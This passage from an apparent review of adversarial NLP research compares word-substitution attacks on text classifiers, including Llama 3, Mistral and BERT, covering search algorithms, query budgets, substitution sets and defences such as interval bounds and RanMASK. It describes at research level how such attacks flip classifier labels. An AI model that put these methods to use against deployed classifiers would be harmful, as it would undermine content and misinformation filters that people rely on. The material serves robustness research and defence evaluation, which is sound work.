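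On this evidence, Yoo and colleagues question whether PWWS is useful, since greedy search succeeds more often and ranking words by masking alone takes fewer queries. Their objection is convincing for single sentences but seems too harsh for Yelp reviews, where PWWS used between a quarter and a half as many queries as greedy search and, with HowNet substitutes against BERT, succeeded more often. With HowNet substitutes on MR, PWWS also succeeded against BERT 73.6% of the time, compared with 53.6% for masking, though it averaged 205 queries rather than 58.

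The benchmark's rule that a word may change only once excludes local search. Particle swarm can partly avoid this limit, since a text can presumably regain an original word by copying it from another text. This might help explain its lead of nearly 12 points over greedy search in the WordNet column. When altered texts must stay similar to the original, a poor early swap uses up some of the permitted change, and greedy search can't undo that swap.

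If that explanation is right, revision could add more under strict constraints than the 0.8 points that Liu and colleagues found without any. Their results for BERT on IMDB are consistent with this. Greedy search reached 91.21%, local search 94.16% and particle swarm 94.78%, so the ability to revise closed most of the gap between greedy search and particle swarm. Testing local search with a similarity constraint on Yelp-length reviews would settle the question, but neither paper did so.

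### Text length and query budgets

Yoo and colleagues plotted query counts against text length and confirmed that the counts grow linearly for methods that rank the words once and quadratically for greedy and beam search.

The WordNet results for BERT show how much this matters in practice.

| Search algorithm | Queries on MR | Queries on Yelp | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 71 | 395 | 5.6 times |
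| Greedy search | 69 | 1,480 | 21 times |
| Beam search, width 8 | 303 | 9,674 | 32 times |

PWWS and greedy search need almost the same number of queries to attack a sentence, but greedy search needs nearly four times as many as PWWS to attack a review. Local search should follow the same pattern as greedy search, since each of its steps also tries every substitute in the text.

Yoo and colleagues also measured success under budgets of up to 20,000 queries per text for Yelp and 3,000 for the other datasets, because an average shows little about what an attacker can achieve with a fixed number of queries. On Yelp and MR, the ranking methods succeed most often when the budget is small, but greedy and beam search overtake them as it grows. The two population methods lag behind. On SNLI, so few words need to change that ranking them isn't worth the queries it uses.

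At the smallest query budgets, even a random order does better than ranking words by masking or deletion. Ranking the words in a 150-word review takes 150 queries, so an attack limited to 100 would run out before its first substitution. With a random order, it could have tried several words within that limit.

Based on these results, they recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, a ranking method for anything longer, and beam search or particle swarm when success matters more than speed. Given Liu and colleagues' results, local search would also be an option for short texts. It needs 344 queries for BERT on SST-2, similar to what a wide beam needs on MR, but no one has compared the two on the same texts and substitution sets.

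### The substitution set matters more

The search algorithm affects the success rate less than the search space does. On Yelp, PWWS succeeds against BERT 35.3% of the time with counter-fitted vectors, 58.2% with WordNet and 95.1% with HowNet, a range of about 60 points. Within a single search space, the gap between the weakest and strongest algorithms is 17 to 24 points.

Even a random search order with WordNet substitutes succeeds more often (53.9%) than the most query-intensive search with counter-fitted substitutes (47.2%). For both models on every dataset in the benchmark, the least successful algorithm in the WordNet or HowNet space outperforms the most successful one in the counter-fitted space. So if one paper reports 50% for local search and another 90% for PWWS, the difference may not be due to the search algorithms.

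The three search spaces also differ in their similarity checks, so the substitution sets may not account for the whole effect. HowNet's larger sets clearly contribute, however, by giving the attack more substitutes to choose from. They also require more queries. PWWS needed 1,300 queries per Yelp review with HowNet, compared with 395 with WordNet and 259 with counter-fitted vectors.

A high success rate can also come from substitutes that change the meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports a success rate of about 97% across five misinformation tasks. The attack takes its substitutes from a masked language model, which predicts words that fit a gap in the text, and can also delete words. Judges who read a sample of the altered texts found that only 7% kept their original meaning, while 63% changed in meaning and 30% were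 nonsense.

An antonym often fits such a gap as well as a synonym does. In this case the beam search was very good at finding texts that changed the classifier's answer, but the correct answer may also have changed for most of these texts. For rumour detection with BERT, the search took about twice as many queries as a genetic algorithm.

### Pseudo-dynamic programming

In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried to find the smallest number of word swaps that changes a label. An adversarial example with three swaps proves that the classifier can't withstand every three-word change, so an attack that needs fewer swaps gives a tighter limit on robustness.

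The pseudo-dynamic programming attack works through the text one position at a time. Trying every combination of substitutes up to that position would guarantee the best result but take too many queries, so the attack keeps only the $K$ most damaging texts. Like dynamic programming, it solves the problem in stages and reuses the results of earlier stages. It is called "pseudo" because discarding the other texts removes the guarantee of finding the best solution.

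To choose the next position, the attack samples some of the texts it has kept, tries the substitutes at every position it has not yet considered, and picks the position where the best swap harms the classifier's prediction most. It then tries every substitute, as well as the original word, at that position in all the kept texts. Beam search instead lets each kept text change a different word next.

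In the earlier "great film" example, the attack with $K = 2$ replaces "great" first and keeps both "fine film" and "decent film". It then tries replacing "film" with "picture" in each and finds "decent picture", which PWWS misses.

Yang and colleagues compared the attack with TextFooler and particle swarm. All three used the same substitution set, which came from HowNet and was filtered by word-vector similarity. It offered at most five words per position, and each attack could change up to 25% of the words.

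| Dataset and network | TextFooler | Particle swarm | Pseudo-dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR, LSTM | 55.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| MR, BERT | 33.8% | 60.7% | 65.0% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 85.4% | 94.7% | 98.9% |
| IMDB, BERT | 71.4% | 87.1% | 89.9% |
| SNLI, LSTM | 59.2% | 50.5% | 76.4% |
| SNLI, BERT | 63.6% | 58.7% | 84.5% |

The new attack had the highest success rate in every row. It also changed the fewest words, averaging 2.87% for BERT on IMDB, compared with 4.31% for particle swarm and 8.47% for TextFooler. Yang and colleagues did not test PWWS or local search, and they do not report query counts in their main results. The attack probably needs many queries because its look-ahead step tries many substitutes, although a graphics processor can run many of these queries at the same time.

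Yang and colleagues compared these results with the worst case for short texts by taking 200 MR sentences and trying every altered version with up to four swaps. For BERT, 67.5% of the sentences had an adversarial example within that limit. Pseudo-dynamic programming succeeded on 65.0% of the full set, particle swarm on 60.7% and TextFooler on 33.8%.

These figures suggest that a thorough search finds nearly all the adversarial examples for short sentences with small substitution sets, while a one-pass ranking can miss about half. For the LSTM, exhaustive search had a success rate of 78.0%, compared with 74.4% for pseudo-dynamic programming and 55.0% for TextFooler. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the sentences differ and the 25% cap allows five swaps in a 20-word sentence but only two in a 10-word sentence.

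### Newer classifiers

The comparisons so far used LSTMs, small convolutional networks and BERT, which dates from 2018. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, attacked six newer classifiers, including the language model Llama 3. They ranked the words by removing each one in turn, then replaced them in that order with WordNet synonyms. The table gives success rates and queries for this attack on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

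| Classifier | IMDB success | IMDB queries | AG's News success | AG's News queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 99% | 425 | 73% | 153 |
| DeBERTa | 70% | 303 | 78% | 154 |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 593 | 72% | 156 |
| GPT-Neo | 98% | 462 | 71% | 153 |
| T5 | 99% | 412 | 67% | 171 |
| Llama 3 | 98% | 430 | 67% | 155 |

Llama 3 was about as vulnerable as DistilBERT, a much smaller model. Only DeBERTa on IMDB was notably more robust, but it lost 95% of its correct labels on Yelp, so it isn't robust in general. However, the attack had no limit on the number of swaps. Its successful attacks on Llama 3 changed 28% of the words on AG's News, so many would have counted as failures under Liu and colleagues' 25% cap.

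Belde and colleagues wanted to rank words with fewer queries. Their hybrid method removes whole segments of the text, picks the one that matters most, and tests single words only when the segment is short enough. On IMDB this reduced the queries for DistilBERT from 425 to 362, with a success rate of 98%. For Llama 3 the best version reduced them only from 430 to 415.

Without a limit on swaps, the success rates hardly depended on how the attack ranked the words, which makes sense because it could eventually replace all of them. Against DistilBERT on IMDB reviews, ranking word by word succeeded on 99% of texts, and ranking by repeatedly splitting the text in half succeeded on 98%. The gap widened with a limit of 15 swaps per review, where the rates were 56% and 37%.

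Belde and colleagues also ran PWWS, but only on DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The table compares PWWS with their word-level hybrid method, using the number of segments they chose for each dataset.

| Dataset and classifier | PWWS success | PWWS queries | Hybrid success | Hybrid queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 100% | 1,498 | 98% | 392 |
| IMDB, DeBERTa | 56% | 1,391 | 70% | 302 |
| AG's News, DistilBERT | 62% | 338 | 72% | 138 |
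| AG's News, DeBERTa | 63% | 333 | 77% | 138 |

The query counts show that PWWS's exhaustive ranking needs many queries on long texts. The success rates are harder to interpret. Both attacks use WordNet, but Belde and colleagues do not say that the constraints were identical, and two results suggest they weren't. On AG's News, PWWS's altered texts were much closer in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of 88% or 89%, compared with 73% or 74% for the other attack. It also seems unlikely that PWWS, which tests every substitute for every word, would fall 14 points behind a ranking that uses fewer queries in the same search space. A stricter filter on PWWS's substitutes would explain both results.

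In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) attacked Llama 3 and Mistral models of seven to eight billion parameters, which were prompted to classify text without task-specific training. The attack has no access to the models' probabilities, so it asks for several guesses and the confidence in each, on a scale from "Lowest" to "Highest", and combines the answers into a score. It then tries substitutes for up to five words in random order and keeps each swap that lowers the score for the correct class. The substitutes come from counter-fitted vectors, with a similarity threshold of 0.84.

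The success rates on SST-2 were 20% for Llama 3 and 18% for Mistral. On AG's News they were 31% for Llama 3 and 38% for Mistral. Successful attacks averaged about 25 queries on SST-2 and 42 on AG's News. An earlier attack that uses only the predicted label had a lower success rate in all four cases and needed three to four times as many queries.

Attacks on Llama 3 with AG's News succeeded 67% of the time in Belde and colleagues' tests and 31% in Formento and colleagues' tests. The lower figure doesn't mean that prompting makes the model more robust, because Formento and colleagues allowed only five swaps, used a different substitution set with a stricter filter, and had less precise feedback to guide the search. Their classifier was also much less accurate on unaltered news items, at 62% compared with 96% for Belde and colleagues' classifier.

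Other recent work focuses on attacks that see only the label. *PivotAttack* (2026) limits the attacker to 100 queries per text, and its targets include the language models Qwen and Gemma. In one set of results, its attack succeeded on 51.5% of MR sentences but only 12.9% of Yelp reviews, whereas long reviews had been the easier target when queries were unlimited. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) also counts queries. It uses GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 as classifiers, all of which have since been replaced by newer models.

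Neither Belde and colleagues nor Formento and colleagues tested local search, so the direct comparison with PWWS still comes from the networks that Liu and colleagues attacked in 2021. Local search may well keep its advantage on other classifiers, because the algorithm does not depend on the type of classifier, but the size of the gain on a large language model is unknown.

Researchers still use PWWS regularly. *RTD-Guard* evaluates its defence with PWWS, TextFooler and two other attacks from 2020, all from the TextAttack library. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) also uses PWWS and TextFooler from that library, and acknowledges that TextAttack offers little support for newer methods. Convenience is probably a large part of why researchers still test defences against one-pass ranking attacks more often than against local search.

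## Why defences must face the same substitution set

A defence changes a classifier, or the way developers train it, so that its answers stay correct under attack. Papers on defences usually report accuracy under attack, and readers compare these figures across papers. The comparison is valid only if the attacks could choose from the same substitute words. In Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, PWWS succeeded against one classifier 35% of the time with one source of substitutes and 95% with another, and few defences differ from one another by that much.

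### What happens when the set grows

A classifier is robust on a text if it gives the correct label to every text in the search space, so it can be robust on the same text for one substitution set but not for another.

Suppose the $i$-th word has the substitution set $S_i$ in one test and a larger set $T_i$ in another, where $T_i$ contains everything in $S_i$ and the constraints stay the same. Let $B_S(x)$ and $B_T(x)$ be the two search spaces for a text $x$, both including the unaltered text. Every text in $B_S(x)$ is then also in $B_T(x)$. Over $N$ test texts with correct labels $y_n$, the worst-case accuracy for $S$ is

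$$A(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x') = y_n \text{ for every } x' \in B_S(x_n)\right],$$

where $\hat y(x')$ is the predicted label and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A text counts towards $A(T)$ only if the classifier labels everything in $B_T(x)$ correctly. That includes everything in $B_S(x)$, so the text also counts towards $A(S)$. Hence $A(T) \le A(S)$.

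In the original "great film" example, suppose the attack may replace "great" only with "fine" and "film" only with "picture". The probability of the positive class never falls below 0.60, so the classifier is robust on this review. If the attack may also replace "great" with "decent", then "decent picture" lowers the probability to 0.40, and the same classifier is no longer robust.

Suppose defence A faces $S$ and defence B faces the larger $T$. If A scores 80% and B scores 70%, we can't tell which is better, because A might drop below 70% on $T$. If A scores 70% and B scores 80%, B is better on both sets, since A would score at most 70% on $T$ and B at least 80% on $S$. So the comparison is informative only when the defence tested on the larger set scores higher. This reasoning also requires $T$ to contain $S$, and the sets from WordNet, HowNet and word vectors are not nested.

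The inequality applies to worst-case accuracy, so accuracy measured with a search that misses the worst case can violate it. If "decent" is the only substitute for "great", PWWS makes that swap, then substitutes "picture" for another word and changes the label. If "fine" is also available, PWWS chooses it instead of "decent" and fails to change the label. A larger set can thus raise accuracy under attack on a single text, though this probably matters little over a whole dataset. Li and colleagues tested five greedy attacks, including PWWS, with increasing numbers of substitutes per word. Accuracy under attack kept falling, but changed little beyond 50 substitutes.

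### What the defences need to know

Developers of many defences have to choose a substitution set to train on. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* uses interval bounds. The method encloses the word vectors of all the substitutes in a box, using the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. It then computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every output the network could produce from that box. If the worst end of the final range still gives the correct label, the classifier is robust on that text. This avoids testing each altered version of the text separately, and IMDB reviews have a median of $10^{31}$ such versions. Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and its upper bound, starting with small boxes that gradually grow to full size.

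The ranges can be much too wide. In the two-number classifier from the discussion of gradients, the attack succeeds when $f = -1 + 2v_1 + v_2 - v_1^2$ exceeds 0. Suppose the original word at $(0, 0)$ has one substitute, at $(3, 0)$. The two words give $f = -1$ and $f = -4$, so the classifier is robust, and $f$ doesn't exceed 0 anywhere else in the box either. But interval arithmetic treats $2v_1$ and $v_1^2$ separately. Combining the highest value of the first, 6, with the lowest value of the second, 0, gives an upper limit of 5 for $f$. Training on the bounds favours networks with narrower ranges.

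The guarantee covers any word whose vector lies inside the box, whether or not the word is in the substitution set. It does not cover words whose vectors lie outside the box.

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces DNE, a method that trains a classifier on random mixtures of a word and its substitutes. DNE draws the mixing weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are positive and add up to 1, and then uses gradients to search for more damaging mixtures. The trained classifier averages its outputs over 16 random mixtures for each text it receives.

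During training, DNE also mixes in the substitutes of each word's substitutes, because the input doesn't reveal which words the attacker has already changed. If "decent" has replaced "great", the classifier will sample words around "decent", some of which may not be substitutes for "great". On IMDB, leaving out the substitutes of substitutes reduced accuracy under a genetic-algorithm attack from 75.4% to 30.4%.

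ASCC, from Dong and colleagues, also trains on mixtures of substitutes, but it uses gradients to search for the most damaging mixtures instead of sampling them.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) describes a classifier that makes many copies of a text, replaces whole words at random in each and takes a vote over its predictions. The paper defines different substitution sets for the attacker and the defence. The attacker may replace a word with any word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original's, while the defence draws its random replacements from up to 100 words that it can reach through chains of such synonyms.

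The size of the defender's set matters even when the attacker's set stays fixed. On IMDB, Ye and colleagues proved robustness for 65.58% of texts with 20 replacement words, 81.16% with 100 and 65.13% with 1,000. Accuracy on unaltered reviews also fell from 88.09% with 100 words to 67.54% with 1,000, presumably because many of the replacements no longer meant the same thing.

Other defences need no substitution set. FreeLB shifts the word vectors of a training text in the direction that raises the loss and trains the classifier on the result. It normally limits the shift to a very small size. When Li and colleagues raised the limit from 0.01 to 1, accuracy under TextFooler on AG's News rose from 30.5% to 45.8%. Removing the limit gave the same result, because the number and size of the steps still restrict how far a vector can move. Their version, FreeLB++, has no limit and takes more steps.

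RanMASK makes many copies of a text, hides randomly chosen words in each, and averages the classifier's outputs. In Li and colleagues' tests on AG's News, it hid 90% of the words in each of 100 copies, so any one swapped word was visible in only about 10 of them. The defence works against substitutes from any source, but hiding so much text reduced accuracy on unaltered news items from 94.5% to 91.7%.

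### Should the defender see the attacker's set?

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* gives attacker and defender the same substitution set. It starts from an earlier genetic attack, which allowed a word's eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vector space, subject to a distance limit and a language-model check. That attack looked up the neighbours again after every swap, so a word could drift from the original through a chain of neighbours, and one swap could permit or forbid others. According to the paper, this makes the attack surface hard to define. It therefore determines each word's substitutes from the original text, which also fixes the search space before the attack begins.

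Dong and colleagues use the same set so that they can compare ASCC fairly with interval bounds. They leave the question of how to build a good set to later work.

Li and colleagues also want every defence to face the same attacks, but they don't let any defence use the attacker's substitution set. They argue that access to it is unrealistic because developers can't restrict the words that attackers choose.

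Both sides agree on a common attack set but disagree about whether the defender should know it. One argument for sharing the set is that a guarantee can only cover specified words. If an attack succeeds by using a word that the developers of an interval-bound classifier never listed, it doesn't refute their proof. Sharing also makes failures easier to interpret. When a defence fails on a hidden set, you can't tell from the score alone whether its training method was weak or its word list was poor.

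Li and colleagues are right about real attackers, but their argument also applies to their own benchmark, because a real attacker isn't restricted to the hidden set either. Testing against one hidden set therefore gives only one measurement of how well a defence copes with unfamiliar words, and the result depends on how much that set resembles the defender's. The set also stays hidden only as long as developers follow the rules, since anyone can obtain the word vectors used to build it.

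Existing substitution sets are far from containing every swap that a reader would accept (WordNet has no synonym for "pie", for example). An attacker can easily find acceptable words that a given set lacks, so robustness on a shared set probably overstates protection in practice. Hiding the set would make little difference if it contained every acceptable swap, because an attacker who wanted to preserve the meaning could never leave it.

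A defender could avoid the problem by covering far more words, but this makes the classifier less accurate. Dong and colleagues considered an extreme version that treats all words linked by a chain of substitutes as the same word. Attacks then have no effect, so accuracy on IMDB was 71.3% with or without one. By comparison, ASCC reached 82.5% on unaltered reviews and 79.0% under attack.

A shared set is more informative for finding the best training method. The hidden set seems more useful to a developer who has to protect a real service, although several hidden sets would be better than one.

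### Hidden and shared sets compared

Li and colleagues measured how much a defence's access to the attacker's substitution set matters. They trained BERT classifiers on AG's News with three of the defences and attacked 1,000 texts using substitutes from counter-fitted vectors. The defences trained on these same substitutes when the set was shared, and on substitutes from GloVe word vectors, which are not counter-fitted, when it was hidden. The next table gives accuracy under TextFooler and under TextBugger, another greedy attack.

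| Defence | TextFooler, hidden | TextFooler, shared | TextBugger, hidden | TextBugger, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 41.2% | 55.4% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 44.2% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | – | 45.0% | – |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | – | 55.9% | – |

Giving the defence access to the attacker's substitution set raised accuracy under TextFooler by 11 to 16 percentage points, far more than chance could explain with 1,000 texts. It lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by at most 0.9 points.

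The attack set was the same in both conditions, so these gains show that the defences, SAFER for instance, became harder to fool with the words in that set. But access to the set also changes the ranking. Under TextFooler, all three defences do worse than RanMASK when the set is hidden and better when it is shared. A paper that took SAFER's figure from a shared-set test and RanMASK's from this benchmark would therefore rank SAFER above RanMASK, the reverse of the hidden-set result.

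FreeLB++, which uses no substitution set, had the highest accuracy in both conditions. When the set was shared, it led SAFER by only half a point (five texts) under TextBugger, which is effectively a tie. Undefended BERT kept 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler, so ASCC and DNE still helped when the set was not shared, but less than half as much as when it was.

The size of the gap depends on how similar the two sets were. The attacker's vocabulary included 69.70% of the words for which the defender had substitutes. For those words, the attacker's set contained 73% of the defender's substitutes. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that about half of the defender's substitutes were also available to the attacker, if the words had similar numbers of substitutes.

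The reverse figure, the share of the attacker's substitutes that the defence had trained on, would be more useful. Li and colleagues don't give it, but it may have been much lower. If a defence trained on eight substitutes for a word, as DNE originally did, and the attacker could use fifty, an overlap of 73% would amount to about six of the fifty. A defence that trained on more substitutes would have done better on this measure.

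Testing defences against the same attack set also doesn't show which is best in general. Li and colleagues used a third attack, BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to find substitutes that fit the sentence. On AG's News, RanMASK had 49.5% accuracy under this attack, while FreeLB++ had 41.8%, slightly less than the original FreeLB. BERT-Attack may differ from TextFooler in more than its substitutes, so the change of set may not explain the whole reversal.

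The comparison with training on altered texts is less fair. That defence reached 38.6% accuracy under TextFooler, but as Li and colleagues point out, it requires knowing the attack in advance, an advantage that FreeLB++ and RanMASK don't have.

### Changes to the set that are easy to miss

Two tests can take their substitutes from the same source and still use different sets if one filters the words. Zhou and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm with and without a language model that rejects substitutes unlikely to fit the context. The filter removed 65% of the substitutes on average. If every word in a 43-word news item had eight substitutes, this would leave 2.8 per word and shrink the search space by a factor of about $10^{16}$.

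Their results for a CNN on AG's News show that the filter affects the scores unevenly. Random replacement, a simple baseline, swaps words for random synonyms during both training and classification.

| Defence | Accuracy with filter | Accuracy without filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 12.1% | 33.9 |
| Random replacement | 74.4% | 51.7% | 22.7 |
| Adversarial training | 82.5% | 75.3% | 7.2 |
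| Interval bounds | 86.7% | 82.7% | 4.0 |
| DNE | 85.9% | 85.2% | 0.7 |

Interval bounds score higher than DNE with the filter but lower without it. Both gaps are small for a test of 1,000 texts, so chance could explain part of this reversal, but not the result for random replacement. On the LSTM, random replacement reached 81.4% with the filter, almost the same as interval bounds at 82.9%. Without the filter, random replacement scored 51.9% and interval bounds 77.9%. A reader who saw only the filtered test would conclude that a very simple defence works about as well as a provable one.

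The filter can also distort comparisons between attacks. In their main results, Dong and colleagues applied the language model to the genetic algorithm but not to PWWS. For the LSTM on IMDB, ASCC kept 79.0% accuracy under the genetic algorithm and 77.1% under PWWS, which makes PWWS look like the stronger attack. An appendix reports that without the filter, accuracy under the genetic algorithm was 76.7%, slightly lower than under PWWS.

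The same happens on SNLI, with a simple network that adds up word vectors. PWWS leaves 75.1% accuracy, and the genetic algorithm leaves 76.3% with the filter but 72.8% without it. So on equal terms the genetic algorithm was at least as strong as PWWS on both datasets. Dong and colleagues kept the filter to match earlier tests of interval bounds. That is a good reason to use it when comparing defences, but it means their table can't be used to compare the two searches.

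Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, changed the set differently, by running PWWS without its named-entity substitutes. These can be among its most damaging (changing a rating of "1/10" to "7", for example). Their defence replaces words with random synonyms both in training and in use, like the random baseline of Zhou and colleagues. They compared it with an earlier defence, SEM, which gives synonyms the same word vector.

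The code for SEM was not public, so Wang and Wang copied SEM's results from the original paper. On AG's News with a CNN, they report 89.9% accuracy under PWWS for their own defence and 67.6% for SEM. They say the experimental settings were the same, but if the original tests of SEM included named entities, SEM faced a larger substitution set than their defence did.

Their version of PWWS may have been weak, since an undefended bidirectional LSTM kept 27.3% accuracy on IMDB in their tests, compared with 2.0% in Ren and colleagues' original experiment. Differences in the networks or the programs may account for some of this gap. It is useful to include an undefended classifier in any such table because its accuracy shows roughly how hard the test was.

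Scores for the same defence also vary from paper to paper. An LSTM defended with interval bounds kept 59.6% accuracy on IMDB under PWWS in Dong and colleagues' tests and 72.2% in Zhou and colleagues'. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 76.8% in both, so the most likely explanation is that PWWS had different substitutes in the two papers.

Ye and colleagues report that interval bounds prove a CNN robust on 79.74% of IMDB reviews. Dong and colleagues report only 75.0% accuracy for a CNN with interval bounds under the genetic algorithm, as do Zhou and colleagues. If all three papers had tested the same classifier against the same substitution set, accuracy under attack should have been at least 79.74%, apart from sampling error, because no attack within the set can change a label that has been proved safe. Ye and colleagues used their own substitution set, based on cosine similarity, so their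 defence probably faced an easier problem.

### The sets in the 2025 and 2026 papers

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and its 2026 successor *S-GBT* train classifiers with growth bounds. The later method also limits curvature (how fast the output's rate of change changes). Neither penalty needs a list of substitutes during training. Like Li and colleagues, both papers call it unrealistic for a defence to have access to the attacker's substitution set.

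Their main tests use three attacks, each with its own source of substitutes: WordNet for PWWS, counter-fitted vectors for the genetic algorithm and HowNet for particle swarm optimisation. This design is reasonable for comparing defences, as long as every defence faces the same substitution set under a given attack.

However, both papers also describe a setting with eight nearest neighbours per word, within a distance of 0.5 in GloVe space. Neither paper explains how this fits with the three sources. It could be the set used to train interval bounds and ASCC, or a common set that replaced the attacks' own sets.

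The reported accuracies for a CNN on IMDB raise further doubts.

| Defence | No attack | PWWS | Genetic algorithm | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| ASCC | 84.8% | 74.0% | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| Growth bounds, 2025 | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| S-GBT, 2026 | 79.4% | 80.3% | 83.0% | 92.3% |

Interval bounds score almost the same under all three attacks. That would be surprising if the substitutes came from WordNet, counter-fitted vectors and HowNet, which differ greatly in size and content, but expected if all three attacks used the set on which the defence was trained. The two growth-bound methods do much better under particle swarm than under PWWS. One possible explanation is that the older defences were tested with one common set and the new ones with three different sets, though the figures alone can't prove this. If so, the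 lead of 8.4 points under particle swarm would not be a fair comparison.

The two papers report identical results for the older defences, to the last decimal. The later paper probably copied them, so its own method may not have been tested against the attacks under the same conditions.

*S-GBT* attributes its large gains under particle swarm to its limit on curvature, which is supposed to prevent this attack from combining swaps that reinforce one another. That may be right, but particle swarm also uses different substitutes from the other attacks. Running all three searches on one substitution set would separate the effect of the search from the effect of the substitutes.

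*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) also compares defences for BERT on IMDB. It reports 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler for its own method and 45.3% for FreeLB++. It also gives eleven results for undefended BERT and defences that Li and colleagues had tested. Ten of these are within half a point of the figures Li and colleagues published, and the exception is SAFER, at 9.5% instead of 39.5%. Li and colleagues capped the share of changed words at 10% for IMDB, while the 2025 paper used TextFooler's default settings for its own method.

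If the default settings allow more changes, the new method faced a stronger attack, which would make its result more impressive. But the table's figure for undefended BERT, 10.3%, is the same as Li and colleagues'. Without a result for undefended BERT under the default settings, readers cannot tell how hard the new test was.

The two growth-bound papers also seem to calculate accuracy under attack differently. *S-GBT* measures it only on texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. This is why its CNN on IMDB appears more accurate under every attack than on unaltered reviews. Multiplying by the accuracy without an attack gives a figure for all texts, which under particle swarm is $0.794 \times 92.3\% = 73.3\%$.

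The 2025 paper attacked randomly sampled test texts and doesn't mention excluding those the classifier had already misclassified. If it included them, its 84.3% is directly comparable with the 73.3%, and the older method is ahead. The same correction puts S-GBT behind the 2025 method in all twelve of their comparisons, which cover two datasets, two networks and three attacks.

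## Attack strength, query limits and model outputs

A comparison of defences can be unfair even when they all face the same substitution set, because accuracy under attack also depends on how well the attack searches, how many queries it is allowed and which model outputs it can access.

For one classifier, one collection of test texts and one search space,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{worst-case accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

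Accuracy under attack can overestimate a classifier's robustness because a search may miss adversarial examples, while certified accuracy can underestimate it because a proof may fail on a text where the classifier is robust.

A stronger search lowers the upper figure and does not change the other two. On AG's News, PWWS and local search attacked the same word-based CNN, from Liu and colleagues, with the same substitution sets. PWWS failed on 18.51% of the texts it attacked, and local search failed on 12.46%. The CNN labelled 90.76% of unaltered texts correctly, so its accuracy was about 16.8% under PWWS and 11.3% under local search. Its worst-case accuracy with these substitutions is therefore at most 11.3%, and the PWWS figure overestimated that accuracy by at least 5.5 points.

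### The gap between the bounds

Interval bounds give the lower figure. Their ranges can be too wide, partly because the box around a word and its substitutes also contains points that don't correspond to any word. Suppose one unit of the network computes $2v_1 - v_2$, the original word is at $(0, 0)$, and its only substitute is at $(3, 1)$. The unit's real outputs are 0 and 5, but the box also contains $(0, 1)$ and $(3, 0)$, so the calculated range runs from −1 to 6. Later layers can widen the range further.

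*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* gives both bounds for 1,000 IMDB reviews and all 9,824 SNLI test pairs. The attack is a genetic algorithm. For the augmentation rows, the training data also included four randomly altered copies of each text.

| Dataset and network | Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
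| IMDB, CNN | Augmentation | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| IMDB, CNN | Interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| SNLI, attention network | Augmentation | 1.4% | 70.8% |
| SNLI, attention network | Interval bounds | 72.4% | 73.7% |

For the interval-bound CNN, the gap is 0.8 points, so even a perfect search could break only eight more reviews. For the CNN with augmentation, the gap is 349 reviews. The attack probably missed some adversarial examples and the calculated ranges were probably too wide, but these figures can't separate the two effects. Interval training rewards narrow ranges, so a certified accuracy near zero is weak evidence about a network trained without it.

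In the SNLI rows, the two training methods are only 2.9 points apart under attack, but a better search over the same substitutions can't reverse their order. Training with interval bounds guarantees at least 72.4% accuracy, while the attack has already reduced the accuracy of augmentation to 70.8%.

The narrow gap depends on details of the training. The network first passes each word vector through a learned layer, which can rearrange the vectors so that a box fits them more closely. Without that layer, no CNN reached more than 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data. Robust training also reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews. The interval-bound CNN labelled 81% of them correctly, compared with 89% for the normally trained one.

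The two CNNs differed in how many swaps a successful attack took, as well as in how many attacks succeeded. The genetic algorithm sometimes fooled the normally trained CNN with only a couple of swaps (changing "found" to "discovered" was enough in one review), but it often needed many, and once changed 15 words. It either fooled the interval-bound CNN with a couple of swaps or failed. Searches differ most in how well they combine swaps, so the choice of search probably matters less against a classifier like the interval-bound CNN.

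The inequality can also be used to check published figures. Dong and colleagues tested interval bounds on two IMDB networks and two SNLI networks. Their results under the genetic algorithm match the 2019 results to the last decimal, so the classifiers were probably the same. Yet in all four cases, accuracy under PWWS is lower than the certified accuracy. For the IMDB CNN, accuracy under PWWS is 69.5%, while certified accuracy is 74.2%.

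The certificates probably cover only substitutes that pass the language-model filter, since the 2019 tests applied that filter at test time. The filter limited the genetic algorithm, but PWWS ran without it and so almost certainly used words that the certificates don't cover.

### Attack results under the name of certified accuracy

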